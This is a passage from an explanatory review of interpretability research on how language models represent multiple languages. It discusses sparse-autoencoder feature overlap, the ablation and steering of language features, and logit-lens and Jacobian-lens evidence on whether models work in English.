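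Karne also checked a model from another developer, Llama 3.1 8B. It scored lower than Gemma 3 27B in every comparison; for the two Serbian scripts, the mean was 0.48 instead of 0.73. This gap may not be an effect of size, because the models had different tokenizers, and the Llama dictionaries had twice as many features and were trained by other researchers using a different method.

Models of similar size can differ much more. In the maths experiment, Bogdanov and Huang used the same recipe to train the SAEs for all five models. In Gemma, 87 to 96% of features were shared across the languages, depending on the layer, compared with 1 to 17% in Phi and 4 to 6% in Llama. In the two Qwen models, the share rose from 11–15% in early layers to 50–62% in later ones. Bogdanov and Huang conclude that architecture matters more than scale.

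Models of similar size can have very different overlap, so size cannot be the main cause of these differences. The evidence that architecture is the cause is weaker, because the models come from different developers and differ in training data as well as architecture, and the experiment does not separate the two. The high figure for Gemma also includes many features that are active on almost any maths problem. The data do not rule out an effect of size within a model family, but such an effect might be small compared with the difference between one developer's models and another's.

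To test decisively whether sharing grows with model size, researchers would need to train models of several sizes on the same texts in the same order, fit equally accurate dictionaries to all of them, and measure how far the overlap between translations exceeds the baseline at each depth. The claim currently depends mainly on a comparison of Haiku with one smaller model.

### Why longer texts overlap more

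Six months after the original test, Jermyn and Gurnee (2025), two members of the same Anthropic team, reported in *Circuits Updates* that the overlap score for translations rises with the length of the text. They considered two explanations.

The rise could be an artefact. Features sometimes fire weakly because the model is uncertain or because the dictionary is imperfect, and others respond to something unrelated to meaning, such as the position in the text. In a longer text, more of these features have a chance to fire at least once. Suppose that a feature has a 10% chance of firing in any one sentence, independently in each language. After $n$ sentences, the chance that it has fired somewhere in the text is $q = 1 - 0.9^n$, and for a large number of such features the overlap score is about

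$$J \approx \frac{q^2}{2q - q^2} = \frac{q}{2-q}.$$

For a single sentence, this gives a score of 0.05. For ten sentences, $q$ is 0.65 and the score is 0.48, even though these features are unrelated to the text's meaning. Karne found a related problem in Gemma. When features were counted based on their strongest activation anywhere in the sentence, scores rose to nearly 1 and no longer clearly separated translations from unrelated sentences.

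Alternatively, the model may need some context before it can represent a text fully. After one sentence, it may represent the subject only vaguely. After ten, it may have activated many specific features, which would be the same in both languages. Jermyn and Gurnee expected this explanation to be right because it fitted their intuitions about models, but they devised a test to check.

They computed the score separately for the first and last sentences of paragraphs in English and French. Last sentences are on average no longer than first ones, so stray activations have the same chance to accumulate in both, and the two scores should be similar if the rise is an artefact. Instead, the last sentences tended to have a clearly higher overlap, as the second explanation predicts.

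They then repeated the comparison with unrelated texts, pairing the first sentence of an English paragraph with the first sentence of a different French one, and the last sentence with the last. This time the first sentences overlapped more, which also fits the second explanation. Early in a text the model has little context, so its active features are fairly general and similar for any two texts. Later they become specific to the subject, so overlap increases between translations and decreases between unrelated texts.

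Features for the opening of a document would be active on all first sentences, related or not, and would raise the overlap there. They may well explain part of why unrelated texts overlap more at the beginning, but they cannot explain why translations overlap more at the end. The opposite directions of the two results are therefore strong evidence against this version of the artefact.

Accumulation could still contribute to the original rise, because Jermyn and Gurnee removed it from the comparison by looking at single sentences and did not measure its effect. Both processes could contribute to the score for a whole paragraph, and how much each contributes is unknown.

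It is also somewhat unclear what the higher score for last sentences means. Lindsey and colleagues found that a feature often stays active over many neighbouring positions. If features for the paragraph's topic are still active at the end, they will be counted in the last sentence whether or not it mentions the topic. The overlap would then reflect features carried over from the earlier text in both languages, and the last sentence itself might be represented no more similarly than the first. Placing the same sentence at the beginning of some paragraphs and at the end of others would help separate these possibilities. Repeating the test with Chinese would also be useful, since English and French are the pair with the most superficial matches.

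The Anthropic team asks readers to treat such notes like a colleague's preliminary results at a lab meeting, not as a mature paper. Even so, because the score depends on length, Karne's figures, which come from the last token of a single sentence, are not comparable in absolute value with Haiku's, which come from whole paragraphs. If both models read the same paragraphs, length alone would not explain Haiku's lead, but it may affect the size of that lead. A more capable model probably makes better use of earlier sentences, which would make the gap narrower for single sentences than for long paragraphs.

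## Shared and language-specific features in open models

An overlap score compares two texts, but researchers can also start with individual features and check which languages activate each one. Public feature dictionaries for the Llama, Gemma and Qwen models let anyone do this. Several groups have sorted features into shared and language-specific ones, then removed some to see which abilities the model loses.

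### Sorting features by how evenly they fire

In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025), Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues ran text in 15 languages through Llama 3.2 1B, a small 16-layer model from Meta. They used the research group EleutherAI's SAEs, which have 131,072 features per layer, about two million in total. These SAEs reconstruct what each MLP block adds to the residual stream, not the stream itself.

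For each feature, the researchers measured the fraction $p_k$ of tokens in language $k$ on which it fires. They scaled these fractions to add up to 1 and computed the entropy

$$H = -\sum_k p'_k \ln p'_k, \qquad p'_k = \frac{p_k}{\sum_j p_j}.$$

The entropy is 0 if the feature fires in only one language and $\ln 15 \approx 2.71$ if it fires equally often in all 15. The "LAPE" in the method's name, SAE-LAPE, stands for this "language activation probability entropy", which other researchers had introduced for neurons.

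Suppose a feature fires on 40% of French tokens, 8% of Spanish ones and 2% of English ones. The scaled values are 0.80, 0.16 and 0.04, and the entropy is 0.60 out of a maximum of 1.10.

The entropy measures how specific a feature is, but Andrylie and colleagues use thresholds to sort features. A feature must fire on more than 10% of tokens and appear in at least 98% of text examples in at least one language. They then assign it to every language in which it fires at least half as often as in its top language. The feature in the example belongs only to French, because 8% is less than half of 40%. If it fired on 25% of Spanish tokens, French and Spanish would share it.

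Only 1,043 features passed, about one in 2,000. Of these, 540 belong to a single language and lie mostly in the middle to late layers. The other 503 are shared by several languages. Those shared by 2 to 8 languages are also most common in the middle to late layers, but those shared by 9 to 15 are concentrated in the early to middle layers.

Related languages tend to share more of these features. Russian overlaps strongly with Bulgarian, the Romance languages overlap with one another, and English is closest to German. Some features shared by only a few languages may therefore respond to similar word endings or vocabulary, which would fit their position in the same layers as the language-specific features.

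Features are classed as "language-specific" here by how often they fire, which reveals little about their subject. GPT-4.1 labelled each feature using the 40 examples that activated it most. Its label for one Korean feature was about King Sejong and the invention of the Korean alphabet. But to pass the threshold, the feature must fire on more than a tenth of all Korean tokens, so it must also fire on a lot of unrelated text. A Turkish feature in layer 10 fires mostly in Turkish but responds most strongly to verb endings in Romance languages.

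### Why the most widely shared features appear early

In Haiku, the overlap between translations was low at both ends of the model and highest in the middle. In Llama 3.2 1B, the most widely shared features are already common in the early layers, where language-specific ones are rare. The frequency threshold probably explains much of the difference, as these invented features show:

| Feature | Fires on English tokens | Fires on French tokens | Overlap score | SAE-LAPE |
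|---|---|---|---|---|
| the concept "small" | 0.2% | 0.2% | shared | left out |
| the word "petit" | 0% | 0.1% | French only | left out |
| punctuation | 13% | 12% | shared | shared |
| French text | 0% | 60% | French only | French only |

Features like the one for "small" contribute to the peak in Haiku's middle layers, and features for single words help make its early layers language-specific. SAE-LAPE excludes both kinds because they fire too rarely. It counts features that fire on almost any text in a language, such as those for common grammar or punctuation, so its results do not contradict a peak in concept features in the middle layers.

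The two methods also count shared features differently. An overlap score is the proportion of a layer's active features that are shared, whereas Andrylie and colleagues report the number of shared features. A layer with few frequent features will therefore have few shared ones under SAE-LAPE, even if most of its active features are common to all the languages. A feature that fires in English, French and Chinese raises all three of Haiku's pairwise scores, but it belongs to Llama's most widely shared group only if it also fires in at least six other languages.

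The placement of the SAEs may also be a cause. A feature that an early MLP block writes to the residual stream can remain there for many layers, but an SAE trained on MLP outputs detects it only where a block writes it. Sharing would therefore appear earlier than it would with an SAE trained on the stream. However, Karne used SAEs on the stream in Gemma 3 27B, and the overlap between English and Russian paraphrases still peaked in the lower-middle layers, so SAE placement cannot be the whole explanation.

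Model size does not seem to explain why language-specific features appear late, because Andrylie and colleagues found a similar pattern in Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. They give the depth of the widely shared features only for the 1B model, so size could still affect where those appear.

### Removing the features of one language

A feature that fires only on French text might have no effect on how the model processes French. Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this with SAEs on the residual streams of Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They ran translated sentences in ten languages through the models and scored each feature $s$ for each language $L$ as

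$$\nu_s^L = \mu_s^L - \text{average of } \mu_s^{I} \text{ over the other languages } I,$$

where $\mu_s^L$ is the feature's mean activation in language $L$. This score depends on how strongly a feature fires as well as how often. In most languages, one feature in each layer scored far above the rest. The researchers ranked the features within each layer, so every layer has a top French feature by construction. Their method therefore does not show where such features are most common.

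For each language and layer, they then removed the top two features by subtracting the part of the residual vector that lies along each feature's direction. This increased the model's prediction loss on text in that language much more than on text in other languages. In some layers of Gemma 2 2B, removing two French features together increased the loss on French text by more than the sum of their separate effects.

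The separation between languages was incomplete. Removing French features barely affected the loss on Japanese but noticeably increased it on Spanish in some layers. In six of the model's 26 layers, the second-ranked French feature was also one of the top two Spanish features.

Deng and colleagues also examined sentences that switch language before the final noun. When a French or Korean noun followed a Spanish sentence, the Spanish feature was more active on it than when the noun stood alone, and the noun's own language feature was less active. Both changes were larger in deeper layers, and larger for French than for Korean. The features evidently respond to the language of the context as well as to the word. The test used only five sentences per language.

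Andrylie and colleagues suppressed all the features of one language at once, in every layer, and measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model chooses between. In one test, they subtracted each feature at a tenth of its maximum strength. Suppressing the Portuguese features raised perplexity on Portuguese by 484, from a baseline of 28, but by at most 11 on any other language. Suppressing the Russian features had a much weaker and less selective effect, raising perplexity by 1.0 on Russian and 2.2 on Korean.

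Suppressing the features shared by all 15 languages, at twice that strength, raised perplexity in every language, by about 2 to 8%. The increase was 2 to 4% in the eight languages that Llama officially supports and 5 to 8% in six of the other seven. Languages the model handles less well may depend more on shared features, or their processing may be easier to disrupt.

On a test of pronoun reference, however, suppressing features of one language could also lower accuracy in another. Suppressing the Japanese features in all layers reduced accuracy on English questions from 81% to 52%, close to guessing, while suppressing the French features left it almost unchanged. When the researchers suppressed features only in layers 3 to 13, English accuracy stayed between 79 and 82% whichever language they targeted.

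Part of this damage may come from the method. Andrylie and colleagues subtract a fixed amount at every token, even where the feature is inactive. Subtracting an inactive Japanese feature on English text pushes the residual stream in the opposite direction, perhaps to values it never normally takes. Deng and colleagues subtract only as much of the direction as the vector contains, which makes their evidence for selective effects easier to interpret.

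Adding language features can change the language of the output. When Andrylie and colleagues added them while Llama was writing code, the model wrote the comments and text strings in the new language but kept the programming syntax in English. Stronger steering changed the language more often but also produced more incoherent text.

Language features also seem to contribute to errors that models make without any intervention. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), which presents a set of SAEs for Alibaba's Qwen models, studied cases in which a model unexpectedly switched to Chinese. It tracked the Chinese feature's pre-activation, the value $w \cdot x + b$ that the SAE uses to determine whether the feature is active. In all five models examined, this value rose on average over the tokens before the switch and peaked at the first Chinese token. This suggests that the tendency to switch builds up in advance,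 although an average can rise gradually even if the value jumps suddenly in each case.

Subtracting the Chinese feature's direction in the final layer, at the token just before the switch, made switches less frequent. Subtracting a feature for an unrelated language had almost no effect, so the result depends on which feature is subtracted. However, it does not show where the error started. The final layer feeds directly into the output matrix, so removing a direction that promotes Chinese words would lower their scores whatever caused the switch.

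### Grammatical features shared by different kinds of language

Languages mark the plural in different ways. English usually adds "-s", Turkish adds "-ler" or "-lar", and Arabic often changes the vowels inside the word. If one feature responds to all of these, it must represent something more abstract than a particular ending.

In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) looked for shared features for grammatical concepts in 23 languages. They studied Llama 3 8B, trained mainly on English, and Aya 23 8B, designed for these 23 languages. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream of each model only at layer 16 of 32, so they did not measure how sharing changes with depth.

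For each combination of language and grammatical category, the researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes the sum of a sentence's residual vectors and predicts, for example, whether a noun is plural. They then estimated how much each SAE feature affected the probe's output. Testing every feature with activation patching would have been slow, so they used attribution patching, which multiplies the change in a feature's value by the slope of the output with respect to that value.

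One study compared the 32 most influential features for each probe between languages. The overlap score reached 50% for some categories, meaning about 21 of the 32 features were shared. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark grammatical gender. Different grammatical values, such as masculine and plural, shared only 13.9% of their multilingual features on average. Masculine and singular shared 40.6%, probably because many languages express both in a single word form.

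Brinkmann and colleagues tested how much the probes depend on shared features by removing every feature that was influential in at least two languages. In Llama, this lowered the probes' average accuracy to 61%, which they describe as near chance. Removing only the most multilingual quarter of these features lowered it to 64%.

The second result is less surprising because the researchers ranked the features by the average strength of their effect as well as by the number of languages, so the top quarter would be expected to have a large influence. The experiment shows that a few widely shared features carry most of the information the probes use, but a probe can detect information that the model does not use when it generates text.

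In one experiment, researchers set a single feature for tense, number or gender to a multiple of its maximum value while the models translated between English, French, German and Turkish. The translation often changed in the intended way, for example from present to past tense, and usually kept its other grammatical properties. The same feature could therefore have the same effect in several languages.

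Some categories required more than one feature. The researchers also had to adjust the strength for each category and language, and the output sometimes degenerated. Some features that strongly affected a probe had little effect on the text the model wrote.

The overlap was similar in the two models for most categories, although one was trained mainly on English and the other on a deliberately multilingual mixture. Models may therefore not need balanced training data to develop shared grammatical features. However, Brinkmann and colleagues trained both SAEs on the Pile, which is mostly English text, and this could have hidden a difference between the models.

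### How the dictionary affects the count

The SAEs that Andrylie and colleagues used on Llama 3.2 1B also learned mainly from English. Their training text is 74% English, according to a breakdown, and the rest is German, French, Spanish and Italian. All five languages have fewer language-specific features than the other ten in the study, even though the SAEs might be expected to have few features for languages absent from their training text. German has 13, for example, while Russian has 26.

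The frequency threshold is one possible explanation. With plenty of English text, an SAE can learn many narrow features, which SAE-LAPE excludes because each is active on less than 10% of tokens. From a small amount of Russian text, it may learn only broad features that fire on almost any Russian sentence and easily pass the threshold. The figure of 540 would then depend on both how finely the dictionary divides each language and how the model represents it. Andrylie and colleagues similarly suggest that English features may be more granular, and that a dictionary trained on equal amounts of each language would represent them more evenly.

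Some of their English features show this finer division. In layer 15, one responds to conversation and storytelling, and another to formal or factual writing. If only English has separate features for these styles, the split lowers the overlap between an English text and its Turkish translation, even if the model represents the style of both in the same way. Features that many languages share can also be split. For most of the grammatical concepts they studied, Brinkmann and colleagues found several features, rather than one, that were influential in nearly all the languages.

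Reconstruction quality also varies by language. Brinkmann and colleagues replaced Llama 3 8B's residual vectors with the SAE's reconstructions and measured how well the model still predicted text. Their scale runs from 0, where predictions are as bad as with the vectors set to zero, to 1, where they are as good as with the original vectors.

| Language | Loss recovered |
|---|---|
| French | 0.93 |
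| English | 0.93 |
| German | 0.90 |
| Japanese | 0.88 |
| Turkish | 0.85 |
| Chinese | 0.81 |

The shortfall for Chinese is about two and a half times as large as for English. The missing part could contain features specific to Chinese or poorly reconstructed versions of shared ones. Sparse features can also miss a signal that affects the output. In *Language Defaults Before Content*, for example, no set of SAE features reproduced the effect of a direction that switches a model's output to English.

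### Training a dictionary on 21 languages

The effect of the training text is easier to isolate when SAEs differ only in the languages they were trained on. In *Multilingual Steering by Design*, Al Ghussin and colleagues (2026) trained two sets of SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, one on English Wikipedia and the other on Wikipedia text split equally among 21 languages. Both sets had the same design and number of training steps. The paper gives the amount of text as 2.1 billion tokens, but the training settings it lists amount to about 123 million.

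For each language, they averaged the SAE's feature activations over all tokens and subtracted the average for the other languages. They used the resulting language vector to steer the model. In one test, they prompted the model in German to translate an English sentence, and steered it with the vector for another language, such as Polish, to try to make it answer in that language. They repeated this for every pair of the 20 non-English languages, then checked the language of the output and the quality of the translation.

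In Gemma, the multilingual SAEs gave better results than the English-only ones on all the reported measures for both translation and summaries. In Llama, the gains were smaller and appeared mainly in translation quality and meaning, while control over the output language was comparable. The SAEs' training text therefore affects how useful the features are for steering, but the size of the effect varies by model. All the scores come from automatic measures, which can miss errors that a human reader would notice.

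Al Ghussin and colleagues also proposed a way to choose the steering layer in advance. They calculate the correlations between the language vectors at each layer and measure how much of the total variation lies along a single axis:

$$f = \frac{\lambda_{\max}}{\sum_k \lambda_k}, \qquad s = 1 - f,$$

where the $\lambda_k$ are the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix. They call $f$ multilinguality and $s$ separability, and choose layers where the two are equal, which means that $f$ is one half. This gave layers 13 to 15 of 32 in Llama (41 to 47% of the depth) and layers 14 and 23 of 42 in Gemma (33 and 55%). Steering between languages worked best at or near these layers, with both English-only and multilingual SAEs. The best depth for steering therefore seems to depend more on the model than on the dictionary.

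But the name "multilinguality" is questionable. Each vector represents how a language differs from the others, so the vectors cannot all point in the same direction. With only two languages, they would be exact opposites and $f$ would be 1, no matter how different the languages were. With 21, a high $f$ can still mean that the languages lie at opposite ends of one axis rather than having much in common. The rule may be useful for choosing a layer even if this quantity does not measure sharing.

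For Llama 3.1 8B, Al Ghussin and colleagues conclude that shared structure is strongest in the early to middle layers and that languages become easier to separate in later layers. This resembles the SAE-LAPE result, although the model is larger and the measurements come from the residual stream. But their vectors are averages over all tokens, so the method, like SAE-LAPE, mainly captures features that fire often, and features for rare concepts such as "small" have little effect on the vectors.

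They also found that Llama Scope, a public set of SAEs for the same model, separated languages less well than the original residual vectors at every layer. Steering with its features had almost no effect. They attribute this to the mostly English training text and the design of the SAEs.

This does not necessarily conflict with the results of Deng and colleagues, who successfully steered the same model with the help of Llama Scope. They calculated their steering vector from the residual stream, so Llama Scope did not have to supply the direction towards the new language. They used it only to detect the original language, adding the vector only where that language's top two features were active.

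## Does the shared space resemble English?

Features that several languages share may still be tied more closely to one of them. In Haiku, the shared features for "large" connect more strongly to the English word than to its French or Chinese equivalents. Such a model might work in English and translate at the end, or it might work with concepts that belong to no language but lie closest to English words. Or the favoured language might be whichever one dominated the training text. Much of the evidence comes from the logit lens, which requires no dictionary of features.

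### From "fleur" to "花"

The logit lens, which a LessWrong author writing as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies a model's output matrix $U$ to the residual stream $x^{\ell}$ at layer $\ell$:

$$p^{\ell} = \text{softmax}\big(U\,\text{norm}(x^{\ell})\big).$$

Each token's score is the inner product of its row in $U$ with the rescaled vector. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The result is the prediction the model would make if it skipped the remaining layers.

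In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) used the lens to look for a pivot language in Meta's Llama 2 models. English made up 89.7% of these models' training text and Chinese only 0.13%, though that was still 2.6 billion of the two trillion tokens.

One of their prompts lists four French words with Chinese translations, such as "neige" and "雪" (snow). It then gives "fleur" and breaks off after the opening quotation mark of the translation. In the 7B model, the last layer correctly ranks "花" first, but in the middle layers the lens gives "flower", which is not in the prompt.

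To see whether this was typical, Wendler and colleagues chose 139 Chinese words that are single tokens and have single-token English translations, so they could read both probabilities directly. The models translated these words, repeated them, or used them to fill a gap in a sentence. The researchers also ran the tests in German, French and Russian, leaving out words that begin with the same token as their English equivalent.

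In translation and gap-filling, all three model sizes showed a similar pattern. The Chinese and English words both had negligible probability in the first half of the layers. Around the middle, the English word's probability rose sharply and then declined, while the Chinese word's probability grew slowly, overtook it and rose sharply in the last five layers.

### English words or concepts close to English

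These curves might suggest that Llama 2 translates "fleur" into "flower" and then "flower" into "花". Wendler and colleagues came to a different conclusion after examining the vectors themselves. They measured how closely a vector $x$ is aligned with the rows $u_t$ of the output matrix, and called the result token energy:

$$E(x)^2 = \frac{\text{mean of } \cos^2(x, u_t) \text{ over all tokens } t}{\text{mean of } \cos^2(u_t, u_{t'}) \text{ over all pairs of tokens}} .$$

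When $E$ is 20%, the vector is typically only a fifth as aligned with the tokens as the tokens are with one another. For translation into Chinese, the 70B model goes through three phases:

| Layers (of 80) | Depth | Entropy of the lens prediction | Token energy | Leading language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | first half | about 14 bits | about 20% | none |
| 41–70 | 51–88% | 1–2 bits | about 20% | English |
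| 71–80 | last eighth | low | rises to 30% | Chinese |

An entropy of 14 bits is close to a random guess among the 32,000 tokens, while 1 to 2 bits corresponds to a choice between two to four. In the English phase, the lens therefore concentrates probability on a few tokens even though the vector points mostly away from the output words. This is possible because of the vectors' lengths, which in the 70B model are about 90 for the rescaled vectors and 1.5 for the rows of the output matrix. At these lengths, a difference of 0.05 in cosine changes a logit by about 7, which multiplies the odds by nearly a thousand. The lens can therefore give English tokens almost all the probability when the vector leans only slightly towards them.

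Wendler and colleagues propose that the middle layers work in a concept space, where a vector lies near all the words that could express a concept but nearest to the English ones. They illustrate this with a three-dimensional sketch, made concrete here with invented numbers. The first coordinate represents language (negative for English, positive for Chinese), the second the concept of a flower, and the third everything else. The output vectors are $(-0.6,\ 0.8,\ 0)$ for "flower" and $(0.8,\ 0.6,\ 0)$ for "花". This example omits the rescaling.

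| State | Vector | Score of "flower" | Score of "花" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept only | (0, 5, 12) | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| Concept and Chinese | (3, 5, 12) | 2.2 | 5.4 |

The first vector contains no English, because its language coordinate is zero. "Flower" still scores highest because its output vector is closer to the concept. The lens can't detect the third coordinate, even though it is the largest and later layers could use it.

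On this account, Llama 2's concepts are biased towards English, which Wendler and colleagues attribute to the amount of English in its training data. English is then a pivot in meaning, but the model does not pass through English words. Token energy supports only part of this account, because it shows that most of the vector points away from the output words, but not that that part is free of English. If the model had a direction for English grammar that no output word used, token energy would also count it as outside the words.

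Some of the detour through English may come from the tokenizer. When the task was to repeat a word, the probability of the Chinese word rose alongside that of the English word or faster, whereas in German, French and Russian the English word's probability still rose first. All the Chinese words in the test were single tokens, compared with 55% of the French, 43% of the German and 13% of the Russian words. Wendler and colleagues suggest that the detour is less pronounced when the vocabulary has a single token for the word in the target language.

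### The case that models decide in English

In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) argue that models make their key decisions in a space closest to English, regardless of the language of the text. They extended the evidence from single words to whole sentences. Four large open models each generated 720 sentences from prompts in the languages studied, including French, German, Dutch and Mandarin. For every word, they checked whether its English equivalent had appeared in the logit lens.

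Llama 3.1 70B, for example, continued a French sentence about a boat gliding over calm water. The lens showed "water", "lake" and "sun" before the model wrote "eau", "lac" and "soleil", but showed no English equivalents for "du" and "le". In a Dutch sentence, "growing" appeared several tokens before the model wrote "kweken", so it may have planned the verb.

The same split between content words and function words appeared in the larger sample. Nouns and verbs often passed through English, while prepositions, articles and conjunctions rarely did in Llama and the multilingual Aya 23 35B. The share of words that passed through English also varied by model. When the models wrote Mandarin, it was 41% for Aya, 55% for Llama 3.1 70B, 69% for Mixtral 8x22B and 71% for Gemma 2 27B.

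Schut and colleagues suggest that more multilingual training leads to less routing through English, and that smaller models may route more because they have less room for separate representations. The first explanation fits Aya and Gemma, which route through English the least and the most, respectively. The second fits less well, since Aya has half as many parameters as Llama but routes less.

Schut and colleagues' stronger evidence comes from an intervention. They built a steering vector for a topic by subtracting the activations for one set of sentences from those for another, and added it to the residual stream while the model wrote. A trial succeeded if the text contained the target word and remained coherent. The test covered 72 words, each with ten example sentences and ten prompts per language. Vectors from English sentences generally worked best. Even when the prompt and output were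 in another language, they worked better than vectors from that language. Schut and colleagues reason that in a universal space, vectors from every language should work about equally well.

But English vectors could also perform better because they are more accurate. A vector built from ten sentences contains the topic, some trace of the language, and noise from everything else in those sentences. If the model handles English best, the English sentences should give the clearest estimate of the topic, even if the topic's direction belongs to no language. Building the other vectors from many more sentences would help distinguish these explanations. If English then lost its advantage, noise would be the likely cause of that advantage.

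The lens result has a similar weakness. The researchers counted a word as routed through English whenever its English equivalent appeared, even if equivalents in other languages appeared too. The lens also cannot distinguish English from the target language when a word is spelled the same in both, such as "water" in Dutch and English.

### A neutral space that reads as English

Alternatively, as the connections in Haiku already suggested, the middle layers may represent concepts independently of any language, and these concepts look English only when decoded with the output matrix. This explains why "flower" appears even if the computation involves no English. It can also explain why function words behave differently. "Lac" expresses a concept that English shares ("lake"), but the choice between "du" and "de la" depends on French grammar, so a model has little reason to represent it in a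 form common to all languages.

Schut and colleagues report a result that fits this view as well as their own. They took a model's internal vectors for the capital of Canada from an English prompt and a Dutch one, and mixed them:

$$\alpha\, x_{\text{Dutch}} + (1-\alpha)\, x_{\text{English}} .$$

If each vector is the sum of a part for Ottawa and a part for the language, mixing vectors from different languages should keep Ottawa intact and blend only the languages. Mixing did not change accuracy much across the capital-city questions, as expected. However, the models tended to answer in English, which Schut and colleagues take as further evidence of an English-centred space. We would also expect this tendency if English words were the best connected to language-neutral concepts.

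The neutral view is harder to refute than the English one, because its proponents can attribute any English word in the lens to the output matrix. But it does make a testable prediction about distinctions that English lacks. French has "fleuve" for a river that flows into the sea and "rivière" for one that flows into another river, while English uses "river" for both. If the model passes through English words, the middle layers should lose this distinction at the position where the model produces the answer, and later layers would have to recover it from the original text. If the concepts are neutral, the middle layers should keep the distinction at that position.

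The two positions also partly overlap, since Schut and colleagues describe a space centred on English and Wendler and colleagues describe concepts biased towards it. They still differ on whether that bias affects what the model computes or only which words appear when a researcher applies the output matrix.

### Whichever language dominates training

If English comes first because it made up so much of the training data, another language should come first in a model trained on a different mixture. The low figure for Aya is consistent with this. *Getting More from Less* (2024) applied the logit lens to Qwen1.5, a model family not centred on English, and found no English in the middle layers. In Mistral 7B, English words did appear before the answer, and their probability grew after additional training that paired Swahili and Hindi with English.

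English is absent in Qwen, but to show that Chinese has taken its place, the lens would have to reveal Chinese words in the middle layers while the model was answering in Russian. The probability curves from Llama 2 tracked only English and the target language, so they could not have revealed a third language of this kind. *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (2025) uses a broader measure, which adds up the probabilities of synonyms in 13 languages at each layer and applies a threshold of 0.1 to avoid false matches. A vector that favoured all 13 languages equally would give each of them at most 0.077, which is below the threshold, so a perfectly neutral state could register as having no language.

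Japanese models provide another test, but the lens needs adapting because many Japanese words take several tokens. *Beyond English-Centric LLMs* (2024) therefore calculates the probability of multi-token words at intermediate layers to compare several kinds of Japanese-related models.

*Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) compared Qwen-3, Swallow and CAT-Thinking, which write out their reasoning before they answer. It applied the lens at the first token of the reasoning on science, maths and programming questions. On science questions in English, non-English tokens had a high probability from the early layers. Swallow and CAT-Thinking had similar curves until the last few layers, where Swallow moved to English and CAT-Thinking moved away from it. The paper concludes that CAT-Thinking's reasoning in Japanese is not a surface effect and begins in relatively shallow layers.

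That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the similarity of the two curves. If Swallow shows much the same pattern and then starts its reasoning in English, the early non-English tokens do not determine which language the model writes in. The measure also cannot distinguish Japanese from Chinese, because the two languages share many characters. The paper treats the lens as suggestive rather than causal evidence.

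These models differ in much more than their languages, so a cleaner test is to train otherwise identical models with and without English.

### What the logit lens can miss

The lens only produces probabilities for vocabulary tokens. The softmax function makes these sum to one whatever the vector represents, and no token stands for "the concept of a flower, in no particular language". Finding an English word therefore can't rule out a language-neutral concept.

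The lens also assumes that a direction means the same thing at every layer. A middle layer could store the concept of a flower along a direction unconnected to the output word "flower", as long as later layers can read it. The logit lens would then show nothing or an unrelated word. The lack of sensible words in the first half of Llama 2 might reflect this limitation as much as a lack of concepts.

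The tuned lens, an earlier method, was meant to correct for directions that change between layers. It trains a separate map for each layer to match the model's final prediction. Wendler and colleagues avoided it because, if the middle layers did contain English, a map trained to predict the final Chinese word would learn to turn the English into Chinese and hide what they were looking for.

Even a correct reading does not establish that the model uses what the lens shows. *Do LLMs Need to Think in One Language?* (2025) proposes the testable prediction that if a model depends on an internal language, disrupting that language should worsen its performance.

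### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic introduced a lens that addresses the problem of changing directions and also supports interventions. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, they used it to study which concepts a model is ready to put into words, mainly in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The method asks how a small change to the residual stream at one layer would affect the final layer. The Jacobian, a matrix of partial derivatives, gives the answer for a single prompt. To find the effect that a direction usually has, Gurnee and colleagues average this matrix over a thousand prompts that resemble pretraining text, and over pairs of positions within each prompt:

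$$J_{\ell} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{prompt},\ t,\ t' \ge t}\left[\frac{\partial x^{\text{final}}_{t'}}{\partial x^{\ell}_{t}}\right], \qquad \text{lens}(x^{\ell}) = \text{softmax}\big(U\,\text{norm}(J_{\ell}\, x^{\ell})\big).$$

Here $t$ is the position of the change and $t'$ is the same or a later position. The lens therefore picks up both the next token and words the model might output later. Replacing $J_{\ell}$ with the identity matrix gives the logit lens.

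An invented example with two coordinates shows the correction. Suppose the first coordinate is how a middle layer stores "flower", and the second is the direction of the word "flower" in the output matrix. On average, the later layers add two units to the second coordinate for every unit in the first. For the vector $(3, 0)$, the logit lens gives "flower" a score of 0. The Jacobian lens calculates

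$$J_{\ell}\,x^{\ell} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 3 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 3 \\ 6 \end{pmatrix}$$

and gives it a score of 6. The ones on the diagonal represent what the residual stream carries forward unchanged.

In Sonnet 4.5, the lens produces coherent words from about 38% to 92% of the depth. Below that band its output is mostly noise, and above it the lens shows the next token. The logit lens becomes useful only at about 62%. The concepts may therefore have been present in Llama 2 before the halfway point, where Wendler and colleagues saw English emerge, though the two studies examined different models.

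The lower boundary could be an artefact of the lens, so Gurnee and colleagues tested for it without the lens. They replaced a country's name in a sentence with a mixture of the embeddings for two countries. In the early layers, the activations varied smoothly with the mixture. From around 38% of the depth, they switched sharply to one country or the other. The model's processing does change at this depth, but the early layers might still contain concepts that the lens cannot detect.

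The lens is limited to concepts with a single-token name. "Photosynthesis" appears only as "phot", and some abstract concepts may not appear in any recognizable form. This affects comparisons between languages, because a lens may show a whole English word but only a fragment of its Russian equivalent. Gurnee and colleagues also built a version for about 12,700 common words of any length, using the model's average activations just before each word. This version handles long words much better, but like the tuned lens, it sometimes shows the final answer prematurely.

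### Chinese and Spanish through the Jacobian lens

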